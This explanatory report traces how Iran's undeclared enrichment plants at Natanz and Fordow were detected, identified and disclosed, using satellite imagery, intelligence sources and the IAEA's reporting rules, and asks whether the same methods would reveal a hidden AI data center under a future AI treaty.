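# How Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were discovered, and whether the same methods would find a hidden AI data center

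## What does it mean to discover a secret site?

Iran built uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Syria built a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar. Neither government declared its sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, but outsiders learned of all three. In recent years, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have gone back to the nuclear record to ask whether a government could hide its computers if states agreed to limit AI development. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly hopeful that states could verify such an agreement if they prepare well in advance. His hope rests mostly on inspections and on mechanisms built into the chips, which leaves open whether anyone would find a data center that its owners had not declared.

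For both nuclear sites and AI data centers, an undeclared facility is one that a state had to report, or would have to report under some agreement, and did not. This is narrower than "secret", because militaries lawfully keep many secrets.

### Two materials, two kinds of plant

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes obtaining the fissile material as a necessary but technically challenging step toward a weapon. Baker calls it the hardest step and describes bomb design and assembly as relatively simple. Looking for a hidden weapons program therefore largely means trying to find the plant that makes the material.

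Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the useful isotope (a variant of the same element with a slightly different weight). Enrichment raises that share. Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant passes uranium gas through hundreds or thousands of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* puts the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade at 90 percent and above. Power reactors generally run on low-enriched fuel, often below 5 percent.

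Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 is done by the time it reaches 5 percent. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant must remove roughly 860 of the 993 heavier atoms, which leaves 7 in 140. To reach 90 percent, it must remove only another 132 or so. This example is simplified, since real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way. Because most of the work comes early, an operator can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material, as Baker notes. Even someone who knows that a building holds centrifuges may not know what its owners intend.

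Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, and essentially all reactors produce it this way, according to *Fissile Material Basics* by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American research group. The plutonium comes out mixed into highly radioactive spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically. The plutonium route therefore requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, while the uranium route requires a centrifuge plant but no reactor.

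A bomb requires only a small amount of nuclear material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that could be enough for one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. As metal, that much uranium would fill less than two liters. This is too small to spot from a distance, so searchers look for the plants that produce such material.

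### What a state must declare, and when

By Baker's count, nonproliferation treaties bind all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The most important, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the reporting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the standard Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, the state reports every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites. It also keeps accounts of the material. Inspectors check these accounts on site, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the type of material.

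The drafters designed this system for plants that states had declared. In the early 1990s, Iraq used undeclared plants to come close to building a weapon, and governments pushed for a stronger system. The result was the Additional Protocol, an add-on agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, including places the state has not declared. Many states have never adopted it. Iran applied it provisionally for some years but stopped in February 2021.

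A declaration helps the searcher even when it is false. Baker points out that having to declare forces a state with something to hide to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to catch. The requirement also lightens the burden of proof. If a state must list every enrichment plant, an unlisted one is a violation, and nobody has to prove that it was meant for building bombs.

All of this depends on when the duty to report begins. Iran's Safeguards Agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The specific deadline is in Code 3.1 of a more technical document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) quotes the 1976 version, which required a state to report "normally no later than 180 days" before the facility was due to receive nuclear material for the first time.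 That left inspectors too little time to prepare, and in 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the rule. Modified Code 3.1 requires preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build or to authorize building, whichever comes first, and fuller details as the design develops.

Suppose a government decides in January 2030 to build an enrichment plant and plans to feed in the first uranium in January 2035. Under the modified rule, it must report the plant as soon as it decides to build it. The old rule lets it excavate, pour concrete and install centrifuges without reporting the plant until the middle of 2034, so a half-finished hall that would be an undeclared facility under the modified rule is lawful. Natanz came to light while the old rule still applied to Iran, so Iran's silence about the plant until then did not necessarily break the reporting deadline.

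Iran and the IAEA have disagreed over which version of the rule applies to Iran. Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003, shortly after Natanz came to light, but announced a return to the old one in March 2007. When Iran reported the Fordow plant, near the city of Qom, in September 2009, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad argued that the rules required six months' notice and that Iran had given eighteen, according to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. Iran's legal argument was that its parliament had never ratified the modification. Acton called this absurd, since parliament had not ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and Iran had accepted other changes to them without asking parliament.

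The IAEA also held that neither party can change or suspend the arrangements alone. Its *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), issued six months before Fordow became public, found Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But it found it "difficult to conclude" that using the old deadline in itself breached the Safeguards Agreement, because the IAEA had accepted that deadline as adequate for some 22 years before 1992. So Ahmadinejad seems to have been wrong about which rule applied, though how serious the offense was remained open to argument. American officials also said that construction at Fordow had begun before March 2007. If so, Iran was in breach even by its own account of when each rule applied.

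The dispute over modified Code 3.1 continues. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), says Iran's latest refusal to apply the rule dates from February 2021. It describes Iran as the only state not applying the rule among those with significant nuclear activities and a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement. The Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution of the same title (2026) restating that the rule binds Iran. In September, the UK government complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that nothing had changed.

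### Noticing, establishing, telling

Discovering a secret plant usually involves at least three events, which can be years apart.

Discovering a secret site can mean detecting it, identifying it or disclosing it. Suppose an analyst compares two satellite pictures of a remote valley and sees a new road, a fence and a heap of excavated rock. The analyst has detected a place that deserves attention, but it could be a mine or an ammunition store. A year later, a customs officer in another country finds an order for specialized vacuum pumps bound for the same valley, and an engineer who worked there describes rows of centrifuges. With this evidence, the analyst can identify the site, which means establishing what it is for. The analyst's government keeps the finding secret for some months, perhaps to protect the engineer, then discloses it by briefing the IAEA and holding a press conference.

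Distinguishing the stages of discovery resolves many disputes about who found a site first, because the claimants often mean different stages. American officials, for instance, said they had known of the Fordow site for several years before they had high confidence that it was for enrichment.

The stages can also come in an unusual order, with a state disclosing a plant and its purpose before inspectors know its exact location. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of a confidential IAEA report. Diplomats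 believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

The evidence for detection and identification comes mainly from four places:

- Satellite and aerial imagery shows signatures, the observable traces of an activity, such as excavated earth, new power lines or heat.
- Procurement intelligence follows the purchase and shipment of equipment, on the reasoning that certain parts point to certain plans.
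- Human sources are people with inside access who pass on what they know, whether as recruited agents, defectors or whistleblowers.
- Intercepted or stolen data, from tapped calls to copied files, can reveal what insiders told one another in confidence.

Baker judges that such evidence is often suggestive but not decisive or internationally credible. A picture can be ambiguous, and a document supplied by an intelligence agency might be forged. Nuclear inspectors can settle the matter by wiping a surface with a cloth and sending it to a laboratory, which looks for particles of nuclear material that the state's account does not explain. Computing leaves no such particles, so an inspector who got inside a suspect data center would have to count chips, examine records or question staff.

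### The parts and the power of an AI data center

A data center is a building full of computers, and one for AI differs from others mainly in its chips. Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, which thousands of specialized processors do in parallel. The chips sit in racks of servers, and fast network links connect the racks so that they can work on one problem. Nearly all the electricity the building uses becomes heat, so it needs chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans, and outside analysts can estimate a site's size from this equipment. A substation steps down high-voltage power from the grid, and batteries and rows of diesel generators usually provide backup.

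The common unit of AI computing is the H100, a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. Newer chips have overtaken it, but analysts still convert other hardware into "H100-equivalents". Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. It never runs alone, though. Nvidia's own server holds eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per H100. A small allowance for network equipment brings that to roughly 1.3 kilowatts, about what an average American home draws over the year. From there the sums are easy:

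- 100,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 130,000 kW, or 130 megawatts (MW)
- 10,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 13,000 kW, or 13 MW

Some papers round the second figure to 10 MW. Both figures are for IT power, the electricity the computing equipment draws at full load. Cooling and electrical losses commonly add 10% to 50%, depending on design and climate, so the larger site might draw 145 to 195 MW from the grid. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so 100,000 H100-equivalents of recent hardware would need less power.

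The amount of computing a violator would have to hide is less certain than the power a given number of chips would draw. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a cheating state might spread one large training run over many modest sites, each with, for example, 5,000 chips. At the same power per chip, a site of that size would draw 6.5 MW of IT power, a twentieth of the 100,000-chip case. A search designed to find giant campuses could miss all of these smaller sites.

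### Who would want to find one

The most demanding searchers would be parties to an agreement limiting AI development. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They say inspectors would have to verify that a state's declared computing follows the rules, that its known data centers have no unexplained use, and that it has no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Without the last check, a state could comply at every declared site and break the agreement elsewhere.

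Rivals might also search for secret sites when there is no agreement, or when one side hasn't joined it. Baker notes in passing that states outside an AI treaty would need to be cautious, behind, deterred or otherwise blocked from harmful development. A government that relies on deterrence, by threatening to sabotage or punish a dangerous AI project, has to know that the project exists and probably where it is. It has less need to convince anyone else, so it might never disclose what it finds.

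Export-control authorities have a narrower interest. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and its officials want to know where restricted chips end up and whether they arrived illegally. The site they are looking for could be a well-known commercial data center.

No publicly known general AI treaty requires states to declare their data centers. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, treat such agreements as something governments may want in the future. In the IAEA's view, Iran breached a reporting duty at Fordow. A large, unannounced AI data center breaches no such duty, so finding one today would not by itself show that a state had broken a promise.

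If states do write such a treaty, they will face the argument over Code 3.1 again, this time about when a data center must be declared. A deadline tied to the delivery of the first chips would let a state legally put up the building, the substation and the cooling plant without telling anyone. If the deadline were tied to the decision to build, an undeclared site would be a violation throughout construction, and searchers would have all that time to find it. Governments may object to revealing the locations, but Baker thinks the objection is manageable because nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

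## Who found Natanz, and when?

American intelligence agencies had probably detected Natanz by late 2001, and they already suspected that Iran was building an enrichment plant there. Iranian dissidents, who are usually credited with discovering the site, disclosed it at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002. Four months later, analysts at a Washington research group became the first to identify it publicly as a centrifuge plant. IAEA officials saw the centrifuges in February 2003. Anyone can check the disclosure and the inspection against documents from the time, but the evidence that American agencies knew first comes largely from unnamed officials.

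### A year of private suspicion

Iran probably began building at Natanz in 2000. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003) gives that year, and the dissidents said in August 2002 that work had started two years earlier. Iran Watch's site profile, *Natanz*, gives 2001.

The best evidence of what the United States knew is a December 23, 2002 article by Mark Hibbs in the trade publication *NuclearFuel*. The article is not online, but the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes its main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). Citing Western officials, Hibbs wrote that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been "hardening suspicions" about Natanz for about a year. They relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance pictures, supported by procurement information. Around June 2002, the IAEA received some of the American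 findings, including the exact coordinates. A handful of its staff in Vienna then checked them against commercial satellite photographs.

Lewis takes this to mean that the United States told the IAEA both where Natanz was and what it was for. The passage he quotes supports only the claim about location. It mentions coordinates and "a limited amount of crucial information", which may or may not have included the fact that the site was for enrichment.

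Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, gave a later date in CNN's *Interview with Mohamed ElBaradei* (2002), broadcast on December 13. He said the agency had learned of Natanz and a second site, Arak, in August. But according to Lewis's Arms Control Wonk post, ElBaradei confirmed the six-month figure to an Associated Press reporter that December. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), cites only media reports from August 2002. Perhaps the agency preferred to cite a press conference rather than an intelligence tip, or perhaps ElBaradei learned in August what a few of his staff had been studying since June.

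Senior American officials later backed the claim of prior knowledge, though without much detail. Secretary of State Colin Powell said in March 2003 that the United States had given the IAEA intelligence about the site, but he did not say when, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA ‘Taken Aback’ By Speed Of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. George Tenet, CIA director at the time of the disclosure, called it "flat wrong" to say that the exiles had surprised his colleagues. Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* contrasts these statements with one by President George W. Bush, who said the sites came to light "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world".

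Tenet's denial is weak evidence on its own, because no intelligence chief would want to admit learning of a huge enrichment plant from an exile group's press conference. Hibbs's report is stronger evidence. He published it within months of the events, and it includes details that a face-saving story would not need, such as the coordinates and the small team in Vienna. But it is still one reporter's account from anonymous sources. Lewis is sure of the sequence, but concedes that nobody will know for certain until the government declassifies its files.

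### What the dissidents got right and wrong

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), which held the press conference, is the political arm of an exile movement, the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK). *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), by the NCRI's US spokesman, places the site on the old highway between Kashan and Natanz, near the village of Deh-Zireh and 25 miles southeast of Kashan. Jafarzadeh said Iran's atomic energy organization was building it under the cover of a project to hold back the desert. He named two construction companies and a front company, Kala-Electric, that handled purchases from an office in Tehran. He also described a quarrel with the governor's office in Kashan, which had been unable to find out what was going on, and said a visiting deputy governor of the province had been turned away.

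That text does not say what the plant was for. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the next day, says NCRI officials described "a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab". An expanded account that December, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), also says the plant was meant to produce fuel for reactors. Analysts took the group to mean a fuel fabrication plant, which turns uranium into finished reactor fuel. Such a plant does not enrich uranium, so by itself it cannot make bomb material. The NCRI was right about the location but wrong about the kind of plant. Kerr is less critical, calling the announcement "largely correct" and treating "fuel production" as ambiguous.

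In February 2003 the IAEA asked about a Tehran workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, evidently the same firm as the purchasing front, and Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts. Looking into that company the previous August might have led to the right answer sooner than taking the NCRI's description at face value.

But a listener in August could not easily tell which leads were good, because Jafarzadeh also talked about chemical and biological weapons, Russian scientists and an exploding steam container, and much of this was hard to check. Kerr reports that IAEA inspectors followed a later NCRI lead to an industrial complex at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, took samples and found no sign of nuclear material. An IAEA official told him in April 2005 that none of the NCRI's reports since Natanz had led the agency to a smoking gun. A group with a strong network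 inside Iran's nuclear program should have done better, which is one reason people have wondered where the Natanz information came from.

### Did Israel supply the tip?

The NCRI credits its own researchers and the MEK's network inside Iran. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to the group around the time the IAEA received them, but he offers no evidence beyond the timing. The more popular theory is that Israeli intelligence supplied the information. The Christian Science Monitor calls this "widely believed" but gives no source.

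Some testimony supports this. Porter (2008), in *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop*, cites a book on the Iranian program by Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar. In late 2006, "very senior" Israeli intelligence officials told them that Israel had known about Natanz for a full year before the press conference but had kept quiet to protect its sources. Porter also cites Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the Iranian monarchist leader Reza Pahlavi, who told the journalist Connie Bruck that "a friendly government" had given the information to more than one opposition group. When she asked whether he meant Israel, he smiled and said that the government did not want to be the public source.

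In a popular history of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal credit a Mossad officer with discovering the plant, citing unnamed "Israeli sources". Porter reports in Middle East Eye's *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'* that he asked Bar-Zohar's research assistant about the sources for this part of the book, and she replied that they could not be discussed.

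These accounts are weaker evidence than their number suggests. According to Porter, Melman and Javedanfar heard that Israel knew about Natanz, not that it gave the information to the NCRI. Ahy described a handover, but he never named Israel, and he worked for a different exile faction. The Mossad history is a celebratory account of the service's triumphs. Porter is a critic of US policy who uses the episode to argue that Israel fabricated other documents about Iran.

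The content of the tip also doesn't show who gathered it. A row with the governor's office sounds like something a local informant would pick up, but that informant could have been working for the MEK or for a foreign service. The claim that Israel passed the information to the group is plausible, and it would explain the group's weak record afterwards. None of these accounts cites a document or a named witness to the handover, so the claim remains unproven. If it is true, Israel detected the site independently or alongside the United States, and the NCRI only disclosed it.

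### What the satellite pictures showed

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington group that studies nuclear proliferation, used the NCRI's directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a company that sells satellite images. It found a picture of the site taken on September 16, 2002. On December 12, CNN reported on the images, and ISIS published its assessment that the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant but "possibly" held an enrichment plant, most likely one using gas centrifuges. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, credits Corey Hinderstein of ISIS as the first person to publicly identify it as a centrifuge site.

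ISIS identified the Natanz site from the image "and other sources", which it did not name. For Arak, where Iran was building a plant to make heavy water (a form of water that some reactors use), ISIS needed only photo interpretation, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*. The Arak plant was probably easier to recognize because it had several towers, 157 feet tall by the NCRI's account, whereas a centrifuge hall from above is mostly a large roof.

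In March 2003, Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, compared the September picture with one from February 2003. They picked out several features:

- Two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 meters, gave a gross area of roughly 32,000 square meters apiece. A third underground building beside them, about a quarter of that size, would provide services.
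- The halls had very thick walls. Press reports citing American officials put them at over two meters.
- In September a road led down into the excavation. By February most of it had disappeared underground.
- Six large white-roofed buildings stood above ground inside their own security fence. They had no exhausts or exits on the roof, and each pair had its own air-conditioning system.

The burial is weak evidence of centrifuges specifically. Albright and Hinderstein thought it was most likely for protection against air attack, and noted that the shape of the entrance tunnel would help shield the plant from a direct hit. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, went further and argued that Iran had probably never meant to declare the site. The size of the halls is better evidence of enrichment, because a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel power reactors needs tens of thousands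 of machines and a lot of floor space. The white-roofed buildings were consistent with centrifuge assembly and testing. But IAEA officials had been inside by the time the March analysis appeared, so its labels for those buildings were not based on the pictures alone.

They also estimated what the plant could do. Allowing about one square meter of floor per machine, they reckoned that the two main halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. Enrichment capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU), and they assumed that each machine could deliver up to 5 a year:

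- 50,000 centrifuges × 5 SWU = 250,000 SWU a year
- Fuel for the 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power that Iran said it wanted: about 600,000 SWU a year
- Highly enriched uranium for three bombs: about 10,000 SWU a year

The plant was therefore too small to meet all of Iran's stated needs but far larger than a bomb program required. Albright and Hinderstein accepted that its size supported Iran's claim to want reactor fuel, but pointed out that 4% of its capacity would be enough for three bombs a year. Iran had told the IAEA in February that the large plant would hold over 50,000 centrifuges, so the estimate was in the right range. But ISIS published it after Iran had given that figure, so it was not an independent prediction. Some press reports at the time gave the number of centrifuges as 5,000.

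A search for sites like Natanz would rule out little, because a plant could make enough material for bombs and still be much smaller. Albright and Hinderstein thought a separate plant would need several thousand machines to make enough for three bombs a year. They warned that such a plant would be extremely difficult to detect. At a square meter each, the machines would fit in a fraction of one Natanz hall.

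The timing of the pictures also mattered. In September the internal structure of the smaller underground building was still visible, but by February the roof almost covered it. Lewis argues in his Arms Control Wonk post that the American tip reached the IAEA at the best possible moment for buying incriminating photographs. An analyst who first looked at Natanz two years later would have had much less evidence.

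Even the best picture could not show whether the halls would hold centrifuges, whether the machines worked, whether anyone had fed uranium into them, or whether Iran wanted reactor fuel or bomb material. Albright and Hinderstein could not tell what many of the smaller buildings were for, and they left several underground structures unidentified.

### What changed once the secret was out

On the day of the press conference, a State Department spokesman declined to comment on the NCRI's claims because they involved intelligence matters. If Hibbs is right, the United States had already given the IAEA the coordinates that it would not confirm in public. Lewis thinks this reluctance to reveal sources is largely why the dissidents got the credit.

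At its press conference, the NCRI described the site's location by a highway, a village and a distance from Kashan. ISIS had no access to the coordinates in the IAEA's files, but it could search using those details. Without the NCRI, commercial satellite images of the site would probably not have appeared on television in December, and independent analysts would probably not have corrected the NCRI's description of the plant.

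It also gave ElBaradei a public basis for questioning Iran. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2002, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, announced a long-term plan for nuclear power and fuel production. NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* says the NCRI's revelation prompted that announcement. ElBaradei then asked Aghazadeh whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz, as the media had reported. Aghazadeh gave some information about Iran's plans and agreed to a visit. ElBaradei told CNN that the Iranians had confirmed they were building several fuel facilities, perhaps including one for enrichment, but had not given technical details.

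It is hard to know whether Iran would have answered without the press conference. If the IAEA already had coordinates and photographs, ElBaradei could have asked the same question in private, but Iran could then have put him off more easily. Even with the publicity, Iran delayed the visit from October to December and then to February.

The December pictures made denial harder, and Iran acknowledged that both sites were nuclear. On December 14 its foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, said they were for generating electricity. According to VOA, he also said Iran would invite IAEA officials to visit before the plants started up. This answer was more defensible than it may have sounded, because the old 180-day deadline still applied to Iran.

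ElBaradei finally reached Natanz during a visit to Iran on February 21 and 22, 2003. Iran declared two enrichment plants there for the first time, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a large underground one. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that about 164 centrifuges were already running together in the pilot plant, without uranium, and that there were parts for some 1,000 more. IAEA officials were "taken aback" by how far the work had come. Iran did not feed uranium into a centrifuge at Natanz until June 25, ten months after the press conference, and planned to start installing machines in the underground halls in 2005.

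Inspectors also used their access to check what Iran had told them. Iran had said in February that it began its centrifuge work in 1997 and had developed the machines from published information and computer simulations, without using any nuclear material. According to the IAEA's August report of the same title (2003), samples from the pilot plant contained particles of highly enriched uranium. This did not match Iran's declarations, though the particles alone did not show where the uranium had been enriched. The agency's experts also recognized the centrifuges as an early European design and judged that Iran could not have developed them this far without testing them with uranium gas.

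Faced with these findings, Iranian officials changed their account of the program's history but still denied having tested centrifuges with uranium. They said that Iran had decided to start the program in 1985 and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. By that account, the program was about fifteen years old when construction began at Natanz. Until then, the work had taken place mainly at the atomic energy organization's premises in Tehran and, from 1997, at the Kalaye workshop.

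## How was Fordow found inside a mountain?

American, British and French intelligence services watched a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom for about three years before they were confident that it held an enrichment plant. Satellite images showed tunnels, missiles and building materials. The evidence of what Iran was building inside seems to have come mostly from intercepted communications and human sources, though the three governments have published very little of it. Iran reported the plant to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, four days before the three countries' leaders announced it. Iran's reasons for reporting it are still disputed.

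### Missiles at the foot of the mountain

After Natanz became public, American officials expected Iran to build a second enrichment plant in secret, because inspectors at Natanz would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium there. An official at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) called another hidden plant the "obvious option" and said American and allied intelligence services had spent several years looking for one.

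Fordow drew the CIA's attention in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to TIME, which interviewed the agency's director, Leon Panetta, for *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Satellite pictures then began to show heavy digging on the mountainside. At that stage Fordow was only one of several suspect sites, Western officials said in a Guardian report that Deccan Herald reprinted as *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*.

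The battery showed that Iran wanted to protect something there, but Iran protects many military sites with missiles. A base just outside Qom already had tunnels and bunkers for storing rockets. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts were sure the site was nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to distract the West from work elsewhere.

Intelligence agencies may have started watching Fordow before 2006. Intelligence officials told the Washington Post that they had studied the site since at least 2004 (*Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*, available from the International Reporting Project). The NCRI, the exile group that disclosed Natanz, also highlighted Qom's tunnels at a press conference in December 2005. Perhaps analysts first looked at Fordow as one military base among many and looked more closely when the missiles arrived.

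The NCRI's role is hard to judge, because a group that names many suspicious tunnels will sometimes name the right one. The week Fordow became public, an Iranian exile group was making claims about other supposed weapons sites. The U.S. State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to embassies, instructed diplomats to say that those sites were not the Qom plant, meaning Fordow.

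### What satellites could see

Paul Brannan of ISIS collected commercial satellite pictures of the mountain soon after the announcement. Brannan, in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, and then Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, described this sequence:

- In February 2000 there were no tunnel entrances.
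- By June 2004 there were two covered entrances and a pile of excavated earth. The site looked much the same in March 2005 and January 2006.
- On June 10, 2006 there was still no sign of new construction.
- On June 17, 2007 large amounts of construction material lay near the entrances, along with what may have been a cement store. (Brannan's captions date this picture June 19.)
- In January 2009 there was much more digging and building.
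- By September 27, 2009 Iran had covered the entrances and a newer excavation.

Natanz was easier to interpret from above, at least until the builders roofed its halls. At Fordow, the builders tunneled in from the side of the mountain, so the halls were never open to the sky. An analyst could see entrances, earth, cement and support buildings. The size of the earth pile might suggest roughly how much rock the builders had removed, but not whether they were making a rocket store or a centrifuge hall, since both require a lot of digging.

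IAEA inspectors later found a utilities building at Fordow with transformers and water chillers. An analyst who recognized this equipment from above would have had a better clue than a tunnel entrance, but many other underground installations, including a data center, would also need power and cooling. One of the American officials acknowledged to reporters that, early in construction, such a facility "could have multiple uses".

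### Learning what was inside

The Washington Post's sources said they had learned from intercepted communications that Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges. They also said they knew how much electricity the plant would use, and that a series of breakthroughs by 2008 had confirmed its purpose. Jacquard said Iranian computers had been infiltrated, but he was an outside consultant and did not explain how he knew.

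There was probably a human source as well. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, names him as Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defense minister. According to unnamed intelligence officials, Akbari began passing nuclear secrets to Britain in 2004. In April 2008 a senior British official flew to Tel Aviv to share what Britain had learned, including about Fordow. By this account, Western agencies had long known about the construction from satellites but had taken it for a military storage site.

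Iran executed Akbari for espionage in January 2023. Britain has never confirmed that he worked for it, his family denies that he was a spy, and he said in an audio message that his televised confessions were coerced. But three Western officials told the New York Times that his information on Fordow was among the intelligence Britain shared in 2008, and two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guard also identified him as the source of the leak.

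In 2009, an official speaking for the White House claimed that the United States had had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended Fordow as a covert centrifuge plant. This does not fit well with the account that Western agencies thought until 2008 that Fordow was a storage site. If that account is right, the official may have exaggerated, or a few American analysts may have had early hints that they did not share or did not fully believe.

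The U.S. government reached "high confidence" later still, in 2009, according to its unclassified *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* of September 25 that year. The Q&A also mentions intelligence that Iran was by then installing the infrastructure needed for centrifuges. That work was inside the mountain, so satellite images alone could hardly have revealed it.

Procurement intelligence barely appears in the public accounts of Fordow's discovery. Iran later told the IAEA that some of Fordow's equipment had come from Natanz and that the plant's centrifuges would be assembled there. Iran therefore probably placed fewer suspicious foreign orders for Fordow than it did when starting its program.

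Much about how Fordow was found remains secret. Panetta would not describe the covert operations around Qom or explain how the CIA had concluded that the plant was nuclear. At the White House briefing, a reporter asked whether the deciding evidence was centrifuges, piping or something else, but the official did not answer. Officials also refused to say which of the three countries had found the site first, or in what year.

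### Five days in September

Iran's letter reached the IAEA on Monday, September 21, 2009. In it, Iran announced a new pilot plant that would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, and promised more information "in an appropriate and due time". The IAEA told the Americans about the letter. On Wednesday, President Barack Obama brought up the plant with Russian President Dmitry Medvedev in New York. The three intelligence services briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday. On Friday, September 25, Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy made their announcement in Pittsburgh.

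Some reference works reverse this order. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* says Iran acknowledged the plant after the three leaders had revealed it "earlier in the month", although its footnote dates their statement to September 25.

Iran's letter was the first disclosure, but the State Department told its embassies that the letter provided no details and that the United States could only "assume" Iran meant the site near Qom. The three governments briefed the IAEA in detail on the plant and on the places that made equipment for it.

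According to TIME, the White House decided that spring to keep Fordow secret and use it as leverage when Iran agreed to talks. If Iran stayed away, Obama would reveal the plant at the UN in September, though the Europeans wanted to go public sooner. But by September Iran had agreed to meet on October 1, and a Western diplomat told the Guardian that revealing the plant then would have brought accusations of "torpedoing the process".

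The officials gave reporters a different reason for waiting. They wanted construction to reach the point where nobody could plausibly deny the plant's purpose. One said they had also learned that governments must present such intelligence "in a very credible fashion". Reporters at the briefing brought up the faulty intelligence on Iraq, which had made it harder for an American government to say "trust us".

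Iran defended itself by citing the old six-month deadline in Code 3.1, since it did not expect to start the plant until 2011. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said Iran was not required to disclose the plant for another year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*.

American officials claimed that construction had begun before Iran went back to the old rule in March 2007, but the IAEA did not need to settle that question. Its director general held in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) that even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it claimed, it should have reported the decision then. Crail reports in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* that the agency's board voted 25 to 3, with 6 abstentions, on November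 27 to call on Iran to stop construction.

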